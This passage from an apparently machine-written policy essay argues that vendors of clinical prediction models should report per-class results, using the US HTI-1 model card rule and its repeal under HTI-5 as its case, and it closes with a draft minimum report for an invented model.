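A hospital with enough staff for 50 calls can see from a vendor's table of per-class results that those calls would reach 30 of the dying patients, but it can't assume that the same will hold for its own patients. The health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model each needed a different threshold for the same recall. A vendor's table can help a hospital decide which models to test locally, but it doesn't replace the local test.

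### What hospitals find out now

Published studies often leave out important results. In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression* (2019), Christodoulou and colleagues found that 79% of 71 studies did not address calibration. In *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues reviewed 519 studies and found that about 16% assessed fairness, bias or toxicity, about 1% assessed calibration or uncertainty, and only 5% used data from real patient care.

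Recall at a stated threshold is also missing from the main results of several studies described earlier, such as *ClinicRealm* and the cancer study by Zhan and colleagues.

There is less evidence about what vendors tell their customers. The California Department of Justice (2026) began an inquiry in August 2022 into the commercial decision tools that hospitals use. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reports in a letter to the federal government that many hospitals relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how vendors built their models, and said that vendors often kept important information proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but described no check on whether this affected bias. Bonta doesn't say how many hospitals answered, and the inquiry concerned racial bias, so the letter supports the premise only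 indirectly.

A government program gives a clearer example, though it involves decisions about payment instead of predictions from notes. WISeR is a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on health AI policy, reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that 84% were approved after clinicians reviewed them. So for every 100 requests, the reviewers approved at least 22 of the 38 that the AI did not, or 58%. The overall change of 22 percentage points doesn't show how often reviewers overruled the AI on those requests. The records behind these figures became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them.

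### The US model card rule

Since January 2025, US hospitals have had a limited right to information about the predictive tools in their certified health-record software. The right comes from HTI-1, a 2024 rule of the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that certifies this software. Certified software that includes a predictive tool must make 31 "source attributes" available to its users, a list often called a model card. The attributes cover who developed and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data, and how well it performs. Developers must also manage the risks of the tools they supply.

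HTI-1 doesn't require per-class results. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) lists "quantitative measures of performance" for a tool's validity and fairness, and a description of any external validation. The requirement doesn't specify recall or the counts of true and false positives and negatives, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting an AUROC.

The rule also has a large gap. According to ONC's *decision support interventions* page, developers don't have to fill in the attributes for tools they didn't supply, even when those tools run inside their software. A hospital that connects another company's note-reading model to its record system may therefore get an empty card.

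Even with a complete card, the hospital has work to do. *SDOH Data as Health Care Data*, a review of law and policy on social information in health records, points out that providers bear the burden of evaluating that information.

### The proposal to remove model cards

On December 29, 2025, less than a year after hospitals began to receive model cards, ONC proposed to abolish them in HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revised seven, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* fact sheet. One of the revisions would have eliminated the cards.

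The proposal (Federal Register, 2025) cites a January 2025 executive order that told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, then gives four other reasons. In a letter of February 27, 2026, California answers all four and argues that an executive order doesn't excuse an agency from justifying a change in its rules.

ONC's first reason was that nobody seemed to use the cards. Software developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to read them, and ONC had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. California replies that providers told its investigators they want this information. It also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important.

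Neither side has good evidence. People who call transparency important in a survey may never use a model card to reject a model, and the coalition promotes its own model cards. But ONC's lack of evidence also means little, because such evidence would exist only if someone had studied how the cards were used and published the results within a year. ONC's argument is also mostly about the wrong readers. Some public commenters, in Nonalgorithmic's summary, pointed out that the cards matter most to a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. A committee can prevent a poor purchase by reading about a model's test data once, even if a night-shift doctor has no reason to read it.

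ONC's second reason was that the expected benefits hadn't appeared. When it adopted HTI-1, it estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from sepsis detection alone, because hospitals would choose more sensitive models. It later said it had found no published research showing that the cards had improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI. California answers that the lack of evidence doesn't justify giving up on transparency, and that if providers find the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them.

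California has the better argument. The estimate assumed that hospitals would compare models by sensitivity (recall), but the rule didn't require developers to report it. A disappointing first year is therefore poor evidence about how a rule with that requirement would perform. The estimate was also optimistic in treating a more sensitive model as a better one, since a developer can raise sensitivity just by lowering the threshold.

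Third, developers of certified software complained that they faced strict requirements while other companies selling similar AI did not. ONC agreed that its authority was too limited to treat them all alike. California points out that the certification standard influences the whole market because nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use certified software, but this doesn't make the rule fair to the companies it covers. Requiring hospitals to obtain a report before they deploy any predictive model would avoid the problem, because the requirement would apply no matter who built the model.

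ONC's last reason was that the requirements burdened developers and discouraged innovation. California argues that removing them shifts the burden to hospitals. Under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health care, providers must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs. This is especially difficult for models that read notes. A note often begins with the patient's age and sex, and may mention race or disability, so a model can use these facts even if they aren't listed as input variables.

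### The final rule

ONC released the final version of HTI-5 on October 26, 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule removes 14 criteria, fewer than the 34 proposed, and revises seven. But it abolishes the model card and the risk management requirement. GAO's procedural review, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the effective date as December 28, 2026. Until then, HTI-1's requirements apply.

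A large majority of commenters opposed removing the model card, according to Nonalgorithmic. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but still held that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It added that the safety of algorithms falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. But the FDA doesn't review many of the tools built into health records.

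The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make health-record software, was still evaluating the rule on the day of its release. It said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but did not mention model cards.

The proposal shortened the list of data that certified software must make available to predictive tools, but kept clinical notes on it. The software would still have had to support models that read notes, even though its developer would no longer have had to show how well its own models performed.

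### What a duty to report would cost

The government estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save $1.55 billion, which is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely. The government does not say how much of this comes from removing the model card. Even if all of it did, the saving would be about $18,000 a year for each of the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the US.

ONC's earlier estimate for sepsis was up to $3 billion over ten years, or $300 million a year, nearly three times the annual saving from HTI-5. The comparison proves little, because the same office produced both numbers to support opposite policies and no longer stands by the larger one.

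The work needed to produce the report is easier to estimate. Once a developer has tested a model, reporting the four counts takes almost no extra work. Breaking the results down by hospital and patient group takes more, but it uses the same predictions. A local test takes the most work, because a hospital has to run the model on its own patients and wait for their outcomes. A hospital that skips this test doesn't know whether the model works there, so a safety case would require it even without a duty to publish.

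Nobody seems to have measured how much harm such reports prevent, so the fifth premise is the least certain. The history of Epic's sepsis model suggests that the benefit could be considerable. Epic released a better version the year after the University of Michigan's results came out, though the timing doesn't prove that the results caused the change. If Epic had published similar counts beforehand, hospitals could have asked about the missed cases before they switched the model on.

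### Reports that mislead

A developer can make a poor model look good without publishing a false number. There are several ways to do this:

- Testing on equal numbers of patients who died and survived inflates precision.
- Leaving out patients who are hard to predict raises recall, as it did for the second Epic model at Michigan.
- Choosing the threshold after seeing the test results makes the model look better than it will on new patients.
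- Including notes written after the outcome can make almost any model look excellent.

A report should state which patients the developers tested, whom they left out, when each note became available and when they chose the threshold. Reporting counts also makes errors easier to catch. The contradictions in the KAMELEON and IyawoBench papers were found by checking the published figures against each other.

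Counts don't help if the model predicts the wrong thing. California's letter describes a widely used tool that was supposed to find patients who needed extra care, but predicted health care costs instead of illness. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the tool underestimated their needs. The tool didn't use clinical notes, but a model that reads notes could make the same mistake if it were trained to predict costs. The tool could have had equal recall for high-cost Black and White patients and still missed many Black patients who were seriously ill. The report needs to define the outcome so that readers can object to it.

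Some developers will lie. The letter mentions a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a health AI company over false claims about its products. Requiring a report wouldn't have made the company honest, but specific counts are easier to disprove than a claim that a product is "highly accurate".

Even excellent results, honestly reported, don't show that patients benefit. Model B could flag 56 of the 80 patients who die without changing any outcomes, because the nurse doesn't reach them or has nothing to offer them. Showing a benefit requires comparing patients whose care team sees the flags with similar patients whose care team doesn't, ideally in a randomized trial. Per-class results are necessary for the safety case because they can show that a model is unfit for a use, but they aren't sufficient.

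### What other rules and guidelines require

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for articles about clinical prediction models. Researchers following it should give the number of patients and outcomes in each analysis, report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and explain how they chose any threshold. If they corrected for class imbalance, they should say why and how, and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. This covers most of what per-class reporting needs, but researchers choose the performance measures, so an article can follow the checklist without giving recall. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) adapts the checklist to language models, with 19 main items and 50 sub-items. Both are guidelines for authors, and neither binds a company that sells a model without publishing a study.

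The FDA regulates software only if it counts as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions, provided the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A doctor probably couldn't do that for a risk score from a language model, so such a model might well count as a device. Hospitals nevertheless use many predictive tools that the FDA has never reviewed. For AI that does count as a device, draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends that developers submit performance results with confidence intervals, including results for subgroups.

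The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty to report per-class results. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs outside certification, or if it triages emergency patients. The instructions for a high-risk system must state its accuracy and the metrics used and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. The Act uses "accuracy" in a broad sense and doesn't prescribe a metric, so a provider might comply with a figure that doesn't show how many deaths the model missed. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028.

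None of these rules and guidelines requires the four counts at the threshold a hospital would use. They mostly call for "performance" or "accuracy", so the developer can decide what to measure.

### A minimum report

The table is a draft of what a hospital could require before using a model, filled in for Model B. Model B and the details of the test are invented. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

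| Item | Model B |
|---|---|
| Use | Choosing patients for a nurse's phone call in the week after discharge, in addition to usual follow-up |
| Outcome | Death from any cause within 90 days of discharge |
| Model | Version number and full prompt attached, both unchanged since the test |
| Patients tested | All 1,000 discharges in one month from two hospitals, none of them used in training |
| Text used | Notes stored by the time of discharge |
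| Prevalence | 80 of 1,000, or 8.0% |
| Majority baseline | 92.0% (Model B's accuracy is 83.8%) |
| Deaths flagged (true positives) | 56 |
| Deaths missed (false negatives) | 24 |
| Survivors flagged (false positives) | 138 |
| Survivors not flagged (true negatives) | 782 |
| Recall | 70% (59% to 79%) |
| Specificity | 85% (83% to 87%) |
| Precision | 29% (23% to 36%) |
| Death rate among unflagged patients | 24 of 806, or 3.0% (2.0% to 4.4%) |
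| Share flagged | 19.4%, or six to seven patients a day |
| Threshold and reason | 10% risk, chosen before the test because clinicians judged a missed death to be as bad as nine false alarms |
| Net benefit at that threshold | +0.041 (flagging nobody: 0; flagging everybody: −0.022) |
| AUROC | 0.86, calculated from the four risk groups |
| Calibration | About 80 deaths predicted and 80 observed; predicted risks of 1%, 9%, 18% and 60% matched the observed rates |
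| Recall where the notes had no palliative care referral | 8 of 30, or 27% (14% to 44%) |
| Results at hospitals that supplied no training data | None yet |

Several of these items matter more for language models than for older kinds of model. The report has to include the exact prompt because rewording the question can greatly change how many patients the model flags, as it did with Qwen3-8B. A vendor that replaces the underlying model should repeat the test, even if the newer model is generally better, because the result is in effect a different product.

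If a model gives only yes-or-no answers, its report should say that calibration and a score-based AUROC aren't available, instead of leaving them out.

The results by hospital and patient group need a table of their own.

| | Patients | Deaths | Deaths found | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 600 | 50 | 40 | 80% (67% to 89%) | 88 | 31% |
| Hospital 2 | 400 | 30 | 16 | 53% (36% to 70%) | 50 | 24% |
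| Under 65 | 400 | 12 | 7 | 58% (32% to 81%) | 30 | 19% |
| 65 and over | 600 | 68 | 49 | 72% (60% to 81%) | 108 | 31% |

Figures for small groups are noisy, as critics of subgroup reporting say. With only 12 deaths among patients under 65, the model's true recall for them could be anywhere from poor to very good. But leaving the row out would hide that nobody knows how well the model works for younger patients. The counts and intervals show this uncertainty, and the hospital can add more months of data before drawing a conclusion. A full report would also give results by sex, race and insurance, with the same caution about small numbers.

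The difference between the two hospitals is harder to dismiss as chance. If recall were the same at both, a gap this large would occur only about one or two times in a hundred. Hospital 1 might deploy the model while Hospital 2 keeps using its nurses' own list and runs the model for longer without showing anyone the flags.

The line on palliative care referrals could change the decision at both hospitals. If patients with a referral would be followed up anyway, Model B's flags do slightly more harm than good, which an overall recall of 70% doesn't show.

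Vendors could fill in most of the report from their own tests, and each hospital could then repeat the tests on its own patients. US hospitals will soon have to ask vendors for this information themselves. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and requiring them again with every model update. A hospital that does this could also require the four counts, which HTI-1 never required.
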